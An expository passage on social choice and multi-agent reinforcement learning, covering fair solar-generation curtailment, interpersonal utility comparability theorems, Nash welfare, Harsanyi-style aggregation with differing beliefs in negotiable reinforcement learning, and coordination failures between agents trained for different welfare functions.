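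## Sharing cuts in solar power and the problem of comparing utilities

Adding up rewards assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to every agent. This assumption is hardest to avoid when the agents represent people, as they do in household solar power. On a sunny day, the panels in a neighbourhood can push the voltage of the local grid above its limit, and the grid operator must then cut some households' output. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, compare six rules for deciding whose output to cut. They simulate five households on a small grid in the Swiss municipality of Walenstadt, with a new decision every 15 minutes.

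### Six ways to divide a cut

A smaller example, not taken from the paper, shows how the rules differ. One household lives near the substation. Its panels could produce 14 kW, and it is using 6 kW to charge a car. Another household lives farther away, could produce 11 kW and is using nothing. Exports from the far household raise the voltage more, so the example counts them twice and limits the total to 12 kW. Without cuts, the near household would export 8 kW and the far household 11 kW, giving a total of 8 + 2 × 11 = 30 kW.

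| Rule | Near household's cut (kW) | Far household's cut (kW) | Total cut (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of potential output | 7 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Same share of potential exports | 4.8 | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| Same exports | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Same cut | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Highest product of exports (Nash welfare) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Smallest total cut | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The Pareto criterion does not help the operator choose among the six rules, because under each of them neither household could produce more unless the other produced less. The last rule maximizes total reward, measured in kilowatts, by cutting only the far household, since each kilowatt that household gives up lets the near one export two more. In the Walenstadt simulation, too, this rule and the Nash rule treated households unequally, depending on their electrical distance from the substation.

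A total in kilowatts is a meaningful physical quantity, and some laws require operators to maximize it. A total of the households' benefits is harder to interpret. If a kilowatt is worth three times as much to the far household as to the near one, maximizing total benefit requires cutting the near household by all 14 kW and the far one by only 2 kW. This allocation becomes optimal once a kilowatt is worth more than twice as much to the far household, but the operator has no way to measure that ratio. Matt and colleagues note that such comparisons are implicit in wholesale energy prices, but they consider them hard to justify for households.

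### Rescaling as a test

Social choice theorists study how to combine individual preferences into a group ranking, and which features of the utility numbers are meaningful. If a feature is arbitrary, changing it should not change the ranking, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which of two days is warmer. Each level of interpersonal comparability therefore corresponds to a set of rescalings that must leave the ranking unchanged. In the table, uᵢ is agent *i*'s utility, and *a* and aᵢ are positive numbers.

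| What the numbers show | Rescalings that must not matter | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's order of preference (ordinal) | any increasing function, different for each agent | dictatorship |
| Also the relative size of one agent's own gains (cardinal) | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | dictatorship |
| Also how one agent's gains compare with another's | *a*uᵢ + bᵢ | sum, possibly weighted |
| Who is better off, but not by how much | the same increasing function for all | return of the agent in a given position, such as the poorest |
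| Both gains and levels (full comparability) | *a*uᵢ + *b* | average with an adjustment for inequality |

The four-outcome example shows which information each welfare function uses. Outcome A gives the two agents returns of (9, 1), and outcome C gives them (4, 4). The table compares A and C after the second agent's returns are changed in every outcome.

| Welfare function | Original returns | Second agent's returns × 10 | Second agent's returns + 10 |
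|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | A (10 against 8) | C (44 against 19) | A (20 against 18) |
| Nash welfare | C (16 against 9) | C (160 against 90) | A (99 against 56) |
| Lowest return | C (4 against 1) | A (9 against 4) | A (9 against 4) |

Agents' returns must share a unit for total reward to be meaningful, but their zeros can differ. Nash welfare allows different units as long as each agent's zero is meaningful. The lowest return depends on which agent is worse off, and changing an agent's unit or zero affects that comparison. Neither change affects Pareto relations, since they compare each agent only with itself, so A still dominates B and D, and C still dominates D.

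### What the theorems permit

The theorems behind the list of permitted rules share three conditions. The rule must rank the outcomes for any utilities the agents might have, and it must respect the Pareto criterion. Its ranking of two outcomes must also depend only on the agents' utilities in those two outcomes, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

If utilities are ordinal and cannot be compared between agents, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem leaves only dictatorship, in which one agent's strict preference always decides. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utilities do not help if they still cannot be compared between agents. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) explains that this is because of independence, which lets the rule use only two numbers for each agent when ranking A and C, such as the first agent's 9 and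 4. If that agent's unit and zero are arbitrary, these could just as well be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0. Judging the size of a gain requires a third outcome for comparison, which independence rules out. The rule therefore has only ordinal information, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, show that giving all agents the same zero adds nothing if that zero is arbitrary. They also prove that when gains are comparable but levels are not, the unweighted sum is the only rule that meets the three conditions and anonymity (the agents' names do not matter).

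A's (9, 1) has the same total as a hypothetical outcome of (4, 6), and the assumptions imply that the two tie. First, (9, 1) ties with (1, 9) by anonymity. Each agent's zero is arbitrary, so subtracting 1 from the first agent's utility and 6 from the second's in both (1, 9) and (4, 6) doesn't affect how they rank. This gives (0, 3) and (3, 0), which tie by anonymity. A therefore ties with (4, 6), which is a Pareto improvement on C's (4, 4), so A must rank above C. Someone who prefers C has to reject one of the assumptions, most obviously the claim that nobody can tell which agent is worse off.

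If levels are comparable but gains are not, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin, which compares the worst-off agents and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off. Unlike ranking by the lowest return alone, leximin puts A above B and D. Besides anonymity, the proof assumes that agents who are indifferent between all the outcomes do not affect the ranking, and that the rule is not leximin's mirror image, which favours the best-off.

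Under full comparability, each permitted rule is the average return plus a term that depends on how far each agent is from that average. This term doubles when all the distances double. Total reward times the equality measure, divided by the number of agents, is a rule of this kind. Roberts points out that this form is still restrictive. If such a rule ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equal, it must also rank (10, 10) equal to (9, 12) and to (6, 18), so it cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Nash welfare is not permitted even under full comparability, because adding 10 to both agents' returns changes its choice from C to A. The products are then 209 for A and 196 for C.

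### Reference points instead of comparisons

An operator who cannot compare households' benefits must give up one of the conditions, and the usual candidate is independence. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, let the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark outcome as well. The permitted rule is then Nash welfare measured in gains over the benchmark:

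(u₁ − u₁⁰) × (u₂ − u₂⁰) × … × (uₙ − uₙ⁰),

where uᵢ⁰ is agent *i*'s utility in the benchmark. Without anonymity, each factor may have its own exponent. If both agents in the four-outcome example get 0 in the benchmark, adding 10 to the second agent's utilities also raises its benchmark to 10, and C keeps its lead.

Shilov and colleagues apply this to farmers who share irrigation water. Farmer *i* gains qᵢ from each unit of water and holds water rights cᵢ, which serve as the exponent. The best division then gives each farmer water in proportion to their rights. The qᵢ drop out, so the planner doesn't need to know them. The drawback is that a farmer who gains ten times as much from each unit gets no extra water, even if everyone knows about the difference.

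*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns the theorems into a procedure for engineers. The designer lists the agents' costs, decides how far they are comparable, chooses any weights or benchmark, and publishes these choices with the resulting rule. For identical solar installations on the same tariff, the procedure gives the smallest total cut if gains are comparable and equal cuts if levels are comparable. If the operator can't compare the households' losses, the procedure gives Nash welfare, with no generation as the benchmark.

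Matt and colleagues also assume that households' utilities are not comparable, but they choose a different rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. It uses two reference points for each household, a fallback uᵢ⁰ and a best case uᵢᵐᵃˣ, and maximizes the smallest value of

(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰) / (uᵢᵐᵃˣ − uᵢ⁰).

In their setting, this moves every household the same fraction of the way from its fallback to its best case. Demir and colleagues use a similar idea when they rescale each agent's reward according to where it falls within that agent's own range.

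The first four rules in the solar example are all versions of this solution. If the fallback is zero and the best case is full potential output, every household gets the same share of its potential output. If the fallback is raised to the household's own consumption, every household exports the same share of what it could export. With that fallback, exports are equal if the best case is own consumption plus the same number of kilowatts for everyone. Cuts are equal if the best case is full potential output and the fallback is the same number of kilowatts below it for everyone.

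The outcome therefore depends heavily on the reference points the operator chooses, with the near household losing between 4 and 7 kW. Rules that use the same number of kilowatts for everyone also bring back a comparison between households, since an operator is unlikely to choose them unless it thinks a kilowatt means something similar to each. Nash welfare is just as sensitive to the benchmark. The cuts are 2 and 8 kW when the benchmark is own consumption, and 5 and 6.5 kW when it is zero generation.

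There is an argument for using own consumption as the benchmark. Hall and colleagues point out that a household's first kilowatts replace power it would have to buy or do without, and their value depends on private circumstances. Exported power earns a steady return, so gains above the benchmark are proportional to exports. The operator can measure exports, and can use Nash welfare without knowing what each exported kilowatt is worth to the household.

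Matt and colleagues prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution because maximizing Nash welfare can make a household worse off when the grid improves. Suppose that two households can have utilities of (10, 0), (7, 7), (0, 10) or any mixture of these, with a fallback of zero for each. Both rules select (7, 7). If an upgrade adds (6, 10), maximizing Nash welfare selects that point, and the first household loses 1 even though all the earlier options are still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (7.1, 7.1), so both households gain. This is a good reason to prefer it if households might otherwise refuse to invest in upgrades. The case is weaker for a one-off decision, because maximizing Nash welfare lowers one household's utility by 14% but raises the other's by 43%.

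### In search of a common unit

Economists have long disagreed about whether anyone can compare different people's utilities. Arrow wrote in 1951 that such comparisons have no meaning, while John Harsanyi defended weighted sums of utilities in 1955 (*Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024). In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) quote Arrow's later question, "What are those objects we are adding up?", and propose an answer. They call utilities comparable if some change can be made in varying amounts and *t* units of it raise everyone's utility by exactly *t*. Money can be that change if each person's utility equals their money plus a term for everything else.

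Two agents whose interests are directly opposed have no common unit, because no change makes both better off. Caradonna and Raines prove that, when a common unit does exist, a rule must be the sum if it uses only comparisons in that unit and satisfies independence, the Pareto criterion and anonymity.

However, there may be several common units, and they can give different rankings. If the unit is one extra point for each agent, the returns are comparable, and their sum selects A. If the unit is the same percentage increase in every agent's return, the logarithms of the returns are comparable, and their sum selects C. Maximizing this second sum is equivalent to maximizing Nash welfare, so Nash welfare is also a sum, in a different unit. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that choosing between units requires further economic or ethical arguments, and they do not claim that any of the units measures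 what people feel.

### When a designer sets the scale

A designer who writes the reward functions can solve this problem more simply, by deciding how the rewards compare. In Commons Harvest, the designer can decide that an apple counts 1 for every agent, and the comparison is then true by definition because the rewards don't estimate anyone's well-being. The same goes for the Cleanup experiment in which two agents earned 2 per apple. Shilov and colleagues accept that the level of comparability can be a deliberate political or social choice as well as a matter of measurement. This approach works well for a firm whose robots' rewards all measure progress on the firm's own project.

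When the agents represent different people, total reward cannot show how much those people benefit. An operator can declare that a kilowatt counts the same for every household, and this may be a legitimate policy, but it does not make a kilowatt worth the same to a family that needs the income to repay a loan as to one that does not.

The people affected may disagree about how to compare their utilities, so asking them to settle the comparison leads back to the original difficulty. *Objective Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1995) studies how to merge conflicting comparisons into one. If the comparisons cover only levels and gains, the only method that meets a few mild conditions is to adopt one person's view. If they also include a meaningful zero, a compromise is possible and takes the form of a weighted product.

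*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) describes a system that serves many people and scores their preferences on a scale its designers chose. The system learns from users' choices between pairs of options, such as music for a shared workplace. Ahmed and Ghasemi warn that optimizing for the average preference can sideline minorities, so they maximize Nash welfare instead. A user's score for an option is twice the probability that the user would choose it over their favourite. The favourite therefore scores 1, and an option the user would never choose over it scores 0.

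Changing a user's unit does not change how Nash welfare ranks the options, so it does not matter that every favourite scores 1. But the ranking does depend on where each user's zero is set. The probabilities measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong, so someone who slightly but consistently prefers jazz gives every other genre a score of 0, just like someone who cannot stand anything else. Nash welfare is then zero unless the program sometimes plays jazz.

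### The axiomatic case for Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that Nash welfare is the right objective when one policy affects several agents with different reward functions. They propose four axioms:

1. A Pareto improvement must raise the score.
2. The ranking of two policies must depend only on the ratio of each agent's returns under them.
3. The agents' names must not matter.
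4. If one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must score the same as it does.

They prove that if each state has at least four actions, only Nash welfare and increasing functions of it satisfy all four axioms. The lowest return violates the first two axioms. Generalized Gini welfare functions, such as Sen welfare, violate the second.

The argument depends mostly on the second axiom. Multiplying one agent's rewards by 10 leaves its ratios unchanged but can change which policy has the highest total, so the axiom excludes total reward from the start. The axiom is reasonable if nobody knows how the agents' units compare, but a designer who does know has no reason to accept it, since it requires ignoring that information.

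Ratios also need a meaningful zero. Mandal and Gan assume rewards between 0 and 1, but this does not make zero meaningful. If one policy gives two agents average rewards per step of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.4, 0.4), Nash welfare is higher for the equal division, at 0.16 against 0.09. Adding 1 to every reward and halving the result keeps all rewards between 0 and 1 and, in episodes of fixed length, does not change how each agent ranks the policies. But the averages become (0.95, 0.55) and (0.7, 0.7), and Nash welfare is now higher for the unequal division, at about 0.52 against 0.49.

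Mandal and Gan also say that Nash welfare satisfies the Pareto axiom because it increases with every agent's return. But it does not increase with one agent's return when another agent's return is zero, so their characterization must be restricted to positive returns.

They also give an argument that does not depend on accepting the axioms. With *n* agents, the policy that maximizes Nash welfare gives each at least 1/*n* of what it would get under the policy that maximizes the lowest return, provided that some policy gives every agent a positive return. Their proof in fact establishes more. Let Vᵢ* be agent *i*'s return under the Nash-optimal policy and Vᵢ its return under any other policy. A small shift towards the other policy changes the logarithm of Nash welfare in proportion to

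(V₁ − V₁*)/V₁* + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ*)/Vₙ*.

At a maximum this cannot be positive, so the ratios Vᵢ/Vᵢ* add up to at most *n*, and no ratio can exceed *n*. Each agent therefore gets at least 1/*n* of what it would get under any other policy, including the one best for it alone.

For example, if two agents can randomize between A and C, Nash welfare is highest when they choose A with probability 4/15. Their expected returns are then about 5.3 and 3.2, more than half of their best possible returns, 9 and 4. Maximizing total reward doesn't guarantee each agent half of its best return. But the Nash welfare guarantee also requires returns to have a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to an agent's returns changes what counts as half of its best.

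## One policy for two owners who hold different beliefs

People who share a machine can disagree about how likely an outcome is as well as how much it is worth. If they all assign the same probabilities to events, a machine that maximizes a weighted sum of their expected returns is Pareto-efficient. If they don't, a machine that keeps fixed weights on their utilities may follow a policy that all of them would have rejected in advance.

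### Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

The best-known argument for weighted sums under uncertainty comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

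1. Each individual's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking, of which lotteries are better for the group, also follows expected utility theory.
3. If a lottery is at least as good as another for every individual, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall.

Together they imply that the overall ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities.

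The premises exclude other welfare functions, such as Nash welfare, which multiplies the agents' returns. Suppose two agents' utilities equal their returns, and compare a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) with a certain (5, 5). Each agent expects 5 either way, so by the third premise the two options must tie. By the second premise, the toss is worth the average of its two outcomes. The product is 9 for both of those outcomes but 25 for (5, 5), so Nash welfare cannot satisfy both premises. The sum is 10 for all three outcomes, so it is consistent with both premises in this example.

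The theorem allows unequal weights. In the four-outcome example, counting the second agent double reverses the ranking of A and C, but the sum satisfies all three premises with either set of weights. Decision theorists derive a person's utilities from that person's ranking of lotteries, and doubling all the utilities leaves that ranking unchanged. Equal weights require utilities that are comparable between people and a further axiom, such as anonymity.

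Greaves accepts this limit but defends Harsanyi against Amartya Sen and John Weymark's separate objection that utilities derived from lotteries may not measure well-being. She thinks this dispute is about words, because "well-being" probably had no precise numerical meaning until decision theorists gave it one.

### A pie that both owners would rather bet

Suppose a machine will divide a pie between its two owners after it observes whether state X or state Y has occurred. Each owner values a share at its square root, so half the pie is worth 0.71 and all of it is worth 1. The first owner thinks X is 90% likely, and the second thinks Y is 90% likely.

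If the machine maximizes the sum of the owners' utilities with equal weights, it cuts the pie in half in both states, and each owner gets 0.71. Alternatively, it could give a share *a* to whichever owner predicted the state correctly. By their own beliefs, each owner then expects

0.9√*a* + 0.1√(1 − *a*).

This is highest when 0.9/√*a* = 0.1/√(1 − *a*), so √*a* is nine times √(1 − *a*) and the winner's share is 81 times the loser's. The winner gets 81/82 of the pie and the loser 1/82, and each owner expects 0.9 × 0.994 + 0.1 × 0.110, or about 0.91.

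Unequal fixed weights do not solve the problem either, because they still divide the pie the same way in both states. Unless one owner gets the whole pie, both would prefer to move a small slice to the first owner in X and an equal slice to the second owner in Y.

Economists distinguish ex ante Pareto efficiency, which compares the owners' expected utilities, each calculated with that owner's own probabilities, from ex post Pareto efficiency, which compares their utilities once they know the state. The even split and the 81-to-1 split are both efficient ex post, because one owner can get more pie only if the other gets less. But the bet dominates the even split ex ante.

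The bet also lowers total utility in both states, from 1.41 to 1.10, and leaves the loser with 0.11 instead of 0.71. A change can therefore be a Pareto improvement, judged by each owner's own beliefs, and still be certain to reduce the total. This could not happen if the owners shared beliefs, because any change that raised both expected utilities would also raise the expected total.

### Weights that follow the better predictor

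Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, extend Harsanyi's formula to a machine that makes a series of decisions for two owners. Each owner has a utility function and a model of how the environment works. Desai and colleagues call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both owners, which is slightly weaker than the usual definition. If the machine can randomize between policies, every such policy maximizes

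w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights that are not negative and not both zero. E₁ is the expectation by the first owner's beliefs, and E₂ by the second's. These weights apply to what the owners expect at the start, but the machine acts after it has made observations. Let *o* be a possible series of observations and Pⱼ(*o*) the probability that owner *j* gave it, given the machine's actions. The same objective is then

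Σₒ ( w₁P₁(*o*) E₁[U₁ | *o*] + w₂P₂(*o*) E₂[U₂ | *o*] ).

The machine can choose a different action for each *o*, so it should maximize each bracket separately. (With several decisions, it works backwards from the last one.) It therefore weights each owner's expected utility by that owner's original weight times the probability that the owner gave to what the machine has seen. If the owners have the same beliefs, P₁(*o*) and P₂(*o*) are equal, so the ratio of the weights never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

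In the pie example, the owners' weights start equal and become 9 to 1 after the machine observes X. With square-root utilities, their shares are proportional to the squares of their weights, so the pie is split 81 to 1. Smaller disagreements can also add up. If one owner gives each of ten independent observations a probability of 60% and the other gives each 40%, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of about 58.

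This calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, so Desai and colleagues treat the problem as if a hidden coin toss had decided at the start whose model and utility function were correct. A standard planning algorithm for a single decision-maker can then find the policy.

Their example uses a cake that a robot can halve or give whole to Alice or Bob. A whole cake is worth 30, half is worth 20, and nothing is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27 by their own beliefs, compared with 20 if it halves the cake. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), an earlier version of the work, proves that no fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities can match this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always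 halves the cake. Below one third, it always gives Bob the whole cake, and above two thirds, it always gives it to Alice.

### Two goals on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the idea in FrozenLake, a simple grid world, to which they added a second goal. The first owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. The second owner wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. They computed the policy with point-based value iteration, which found good plans for a sample of 331 possible weights and used them to approximate the plans for all other weights.

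When moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move shifted weight to the first owner, who had given success a probability of 100%, while the second had given it 80%. After eight successes, the ratio of the first owner's weight to the second's had grown by a factor of 1/0.8⁸, or about 6, and the agent turned towards goal 1.

In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. An owner with zero weight can never regain influence. If the first owner had allowed a 1% chance of failure, the ratio of the two owners' weights would have changed by a factor of only 20.

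An owner who is losing the bet may want to stop cooperating, so Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing owner still expected. They simulated 100 runs from each point on the agent's path, using that owner's model. The second owner's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned towards goal 1, then fell sharply. The first owner's collapsed as soon as the agent slipped.

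These small experiments show that the planner behaves as the theorem predicts, but not that real owners would accept such a policy. One reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the paper, objected that people often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favours someone else. The reviewer also doubted that owners could or would describe their beliefs precisely enough. Another reviewer pointed out that this is not really reinforcement learning, because the machine plans from models it already has and does not learn from rewards.

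That second reviewer also thought that the method discourages cheating, because an owner gains influence by supplying an accurate model. The pie example shows that an owner can still gain by lying. Suppose that the first owner believes X has a probability of 90% but claims that X and Y are equally likely. With equal initial weights, that owner gets 96% of the pie in X and 24% in Y. Under the first owner's true beliefs, its expected utility rises from 0.91 to 0.93, while the second owner's drops to 0.81. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists honest reporting among the theory's unsolved problems.

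### Agreement for contradictory reasons

The two pie owners cannot both be right, since X cannot have a probability of both 90% and 10%. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that an outside observer has no reason to respect agreement of this kind. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour, but for conflicting reasons. One group wants it because they expect it to sweep away the old way of life. The other group expects it to bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment both accept a two-thirds voting rule because each side expects to have more than two thirds of the votes.

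*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test that excludes such cases without requiring people to have the same beliefs. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it under their own beliefs and would all still prefer it under some shared belief. For example, an entrepreneur who thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success might sell half the profits to an investor who thinks it has a 30% chance. The deal passes because both would also want it if they agreed on 30%. The pie bet fails because it lowers total utility in both states, so under any shared belief at least one owner would expect to lose.

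An agreement can pass this test and still be unwise. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own and put it back. If both draw white, each thinks the other probably drew black, so the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Both would welcome a policy that pays them if the number is odd and costs them money if it is even. The policy passes the test, but both will lose money because they drew two white balls.

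If they told each other their estimates, each would realize that the other had also drawn white. Critch and Russell assume that the owners have already done this, so each knows what the other believes and they still disagree. Critch suggests that an owner might also trade some influence over the machine for the other's information.

### Why a planner with one belief must ignore someone

Mongin also discusses a theorem about planners who have a single probability for each event and a single utility function. If such a planner respects every unanimous strict preference, it must adopt one individual's probabilities or utilities. In the pie example, a planner with fixed positive weights on both owners divides the pie the same way in both states, whatever probabilities it assigns to them, even though both owners would rather bet. Desai and colleagues avoid this result because their machine always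 evaluates each owner's utility with that owner's own beliefs, rather than combining the owners' beliefs into one.

Allowing a planner to be unsure of the probabilities helps little. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people and planners who consider some probabilities more plausible than others without settling on one. The planner must still ignore someone unless there is a probability distribution that everyone considers most plausible, and even a slight difference in beliefs can rule this out. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) instead weakens the Pareto principle by limiting it to cases where people share the same tastes.

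### What voluntary owners will accept

Critch argues that the owners should be allowed to bet because nobody can make them share a machine. Each owner will judge a proposed policy by their own expectations, and if it is not attractive enough, they will build separate machines. Critch is most concerned about countries that might otherwise race to develop powerful military AI, which would leave less time to make it safe.

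This explains why owners might insist on a bet, but it does not answer Mongin's objection, because people can freely agree to something that rests on a mistake. Whether the owners need a bet also depends on what they could get separately. If each pie owner expects 0.6 from a separate machine, the even split is good enough, but if each expects 0.8, only a bet will persuade them to share a machine.

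Critch and Russell note that a contract like this bet works only if the owners still uphold it after learning who was right. Suppose the loser can back out at that point and get an outcome worth 0.5 elsewhere. The 81-to-1 split gives the loser only 0.11, so the loser would leave. A smaller bet that leaves the loser a quarter of the pie, worth 0.5, removes this incentive. Each owner then expects 0.9 × 0.866 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.83, which is still more than the 0.71 from an even split.

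## Agents built to pursue different welfare functions

Owners who cannot agree on terms for sharing a machine may each build their own, and those machines may later have to interact. One designer might train an agent to maximize total reward while another trains for equality, and both might consider their agents cooperative. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this normative disagreement. In the paper's experiments, such agents can both end up with less than if they had both followed either designer's standard.

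### Why symmetric games hide the problem

Most of the social dilemmas that researchers study cannot reveal this problem because they are symmetric, meaning that whenever returns of (*a*, *b*) are feasible, so are (*b*, *a*). In such a game, the agents can use a coin toss that both see to choose between the outcome with the highest total and its mirror image. Each agent then expects half of the highest total. No outcome gives the worse-off agent more than this, because the lower of two returns is never more than half their sum. No outcome with nonnegative returns has a higher product, either. The same plan therefore maximizes total reward, Nash welfare and the lowest return, so designers who disagree about which of these to maximize can still build compatible agents.

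For example, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They get (3, 2) if both choose Bach, (2, 3) if both choose Stravinsky and nothing if they go separately. Tossing a coin to choose the concert gives each 2.5 on average, which is best by all three measures.

Even without a coin, the measures usually agree in symmetric games. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios for language models based on such games. In 90% of them, the same outcomes maximize total reward, Nash welfare and the lowest return. The exceptions are all versions of Chicken.

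### Three cooperative outcomes in one game

Stastny and colleagues make the concert game asymmetric by changing the payoffs:

| | Second agent chooses Bach | Second agent chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent chooses Bach** | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **First agent chooses Stravinsky** | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

The welfare functions now recommend different plans, all of them Pareto-efficient:

| Welfare function | Best plan | Returns | Total | Product |
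|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | always Bach | (4, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Nash welfare | coin toss | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Lowest return | always Stravinsky | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |

If the first agent's designer cares about the total return and the second agent's designer cares about the lowest return, one agent always chooses Bach and the other always chooses Stravinsky, so both get nothing.

Punishment can make this conflict permanent. Suppose each agent responds to a departure from its plan with the choice that most limits the other's payoff. The first agent then chooses Bach, which holds the second to at most 1, and the second chooses Stravinsky, which holds the first to at most 2. Each therefore punishes the other by repeating the choice that caused the conflict. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of repeated games, some policies are optimal for their own welfare functions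 but produce lasting mutual punishment when paired. The proof does not show that learning algorithms will find such policies.

More forgiving agents also face a limit if each was trained as part of an equilibrium. Against a partner trained for (2, 2), the first agent cannot gain by departing from that plan, so it gets at most 2. By the same argument, the second agent gets at most 1 against a partner trained for (4, 1). Both designers' plans therefore dominate even the best possible result, (2, 1).

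Agents can fail to reach an agreement even when their designers' welfare functions recommend similar splits. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents divide a pie. The first agent's utility is the size of its share, and the second's is the square root of its share. The first agent gets 67% of the pie under Nash welfare and 62% under equal utility, and a short calculation shows that it gets 75% when total utility is maximized. If the first agent insists on 75% and the second insists on the 38% it would get under equal utility, their demands add up to 113% of the pie. If the pie is divided only when they agree, neither gets any of it.

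### How a welfare function enters the learning algorithm

Stastny and colleagues tested two algorithms. One of them, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, trains a joint policy that maximizes total reward and a separate policy for punishment. During play, the agent compares the reward its partner got with the reward the partner would have got from the cooperative action. If the partner has gained by departing from the joint policy, the agent uses simulations to decide how long to punish it.

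In the modified version, the cooperative policy can maximize any welfare function. The experiments use total reward and an inequity-averse alternative,

V₁ + V₂ − β E[|e₁ − e₂|],

where Vᵢ is agent *i*'s expected return, eᵢ is a running sum of its rewards in which older rewards fade, and β sets the penalty for inequality. An earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, explains that the choice was mainly for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximize both functions.

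The other algorithm, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. Each agent tries to raise its own return but also takes into account how its policy will affect what its partner learns next. The first agent's parameters θ₁ change by

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent *i*'s parameters, and δ and η are step sizes. The first term is ordinary learning. The second combines how the partner's parameters affect the first agent's return with how the first agent's parameters affect the direction of the partner's learning. In the asymmetric concert game, different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, so chance played the part of the designer's choice.

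### Partners trained together and apart

The draft reports average payoffs per round in the repeated concert game, from 40 training runs per setting:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, total reward, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, total reward, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
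| amTFT, inequity-averse, together or separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, different welfare functions | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When amTFT agents shared a welfare function, they did almost as well with partners from another training run as with partners from their own, so separate training was not the whole problem. LOLA agents from separate runs also cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The amTFT agents with different welfare functions did not punish each other in the concert game. A partner gains nothing by choosing the other concert, so the algorithm does not detect a defection, and each agent continues with its own plan.

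Punishment did occur in a new version of the coin game. Two coins appear at a time. The agents can collect a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and only the agent of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement" coin. Total reward is highest if they always collect the cooperation coin, but one agent earns more from it than the other. Under the inequity-averse welfare function, the other agent can therefore take a disagreement coin now and then. Agents sometimes classified this as defection and punished it, although it served an impartial welfare function.

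### Accepting more than one welfare function

Stastny and colleagues then gave amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions. If the partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again at random from its set, and punishes only behaviour that still counts as defection. The table shows the results in the new coin game. Scores use whichever of the two welfare functions gives the higher value, where 0 means that the agents prevent each other from collecting anything and 1 is the best possible result.

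| | Partner accepts total reward | Partner accepts inequity-averse | Partner accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts total reward** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Accepts inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

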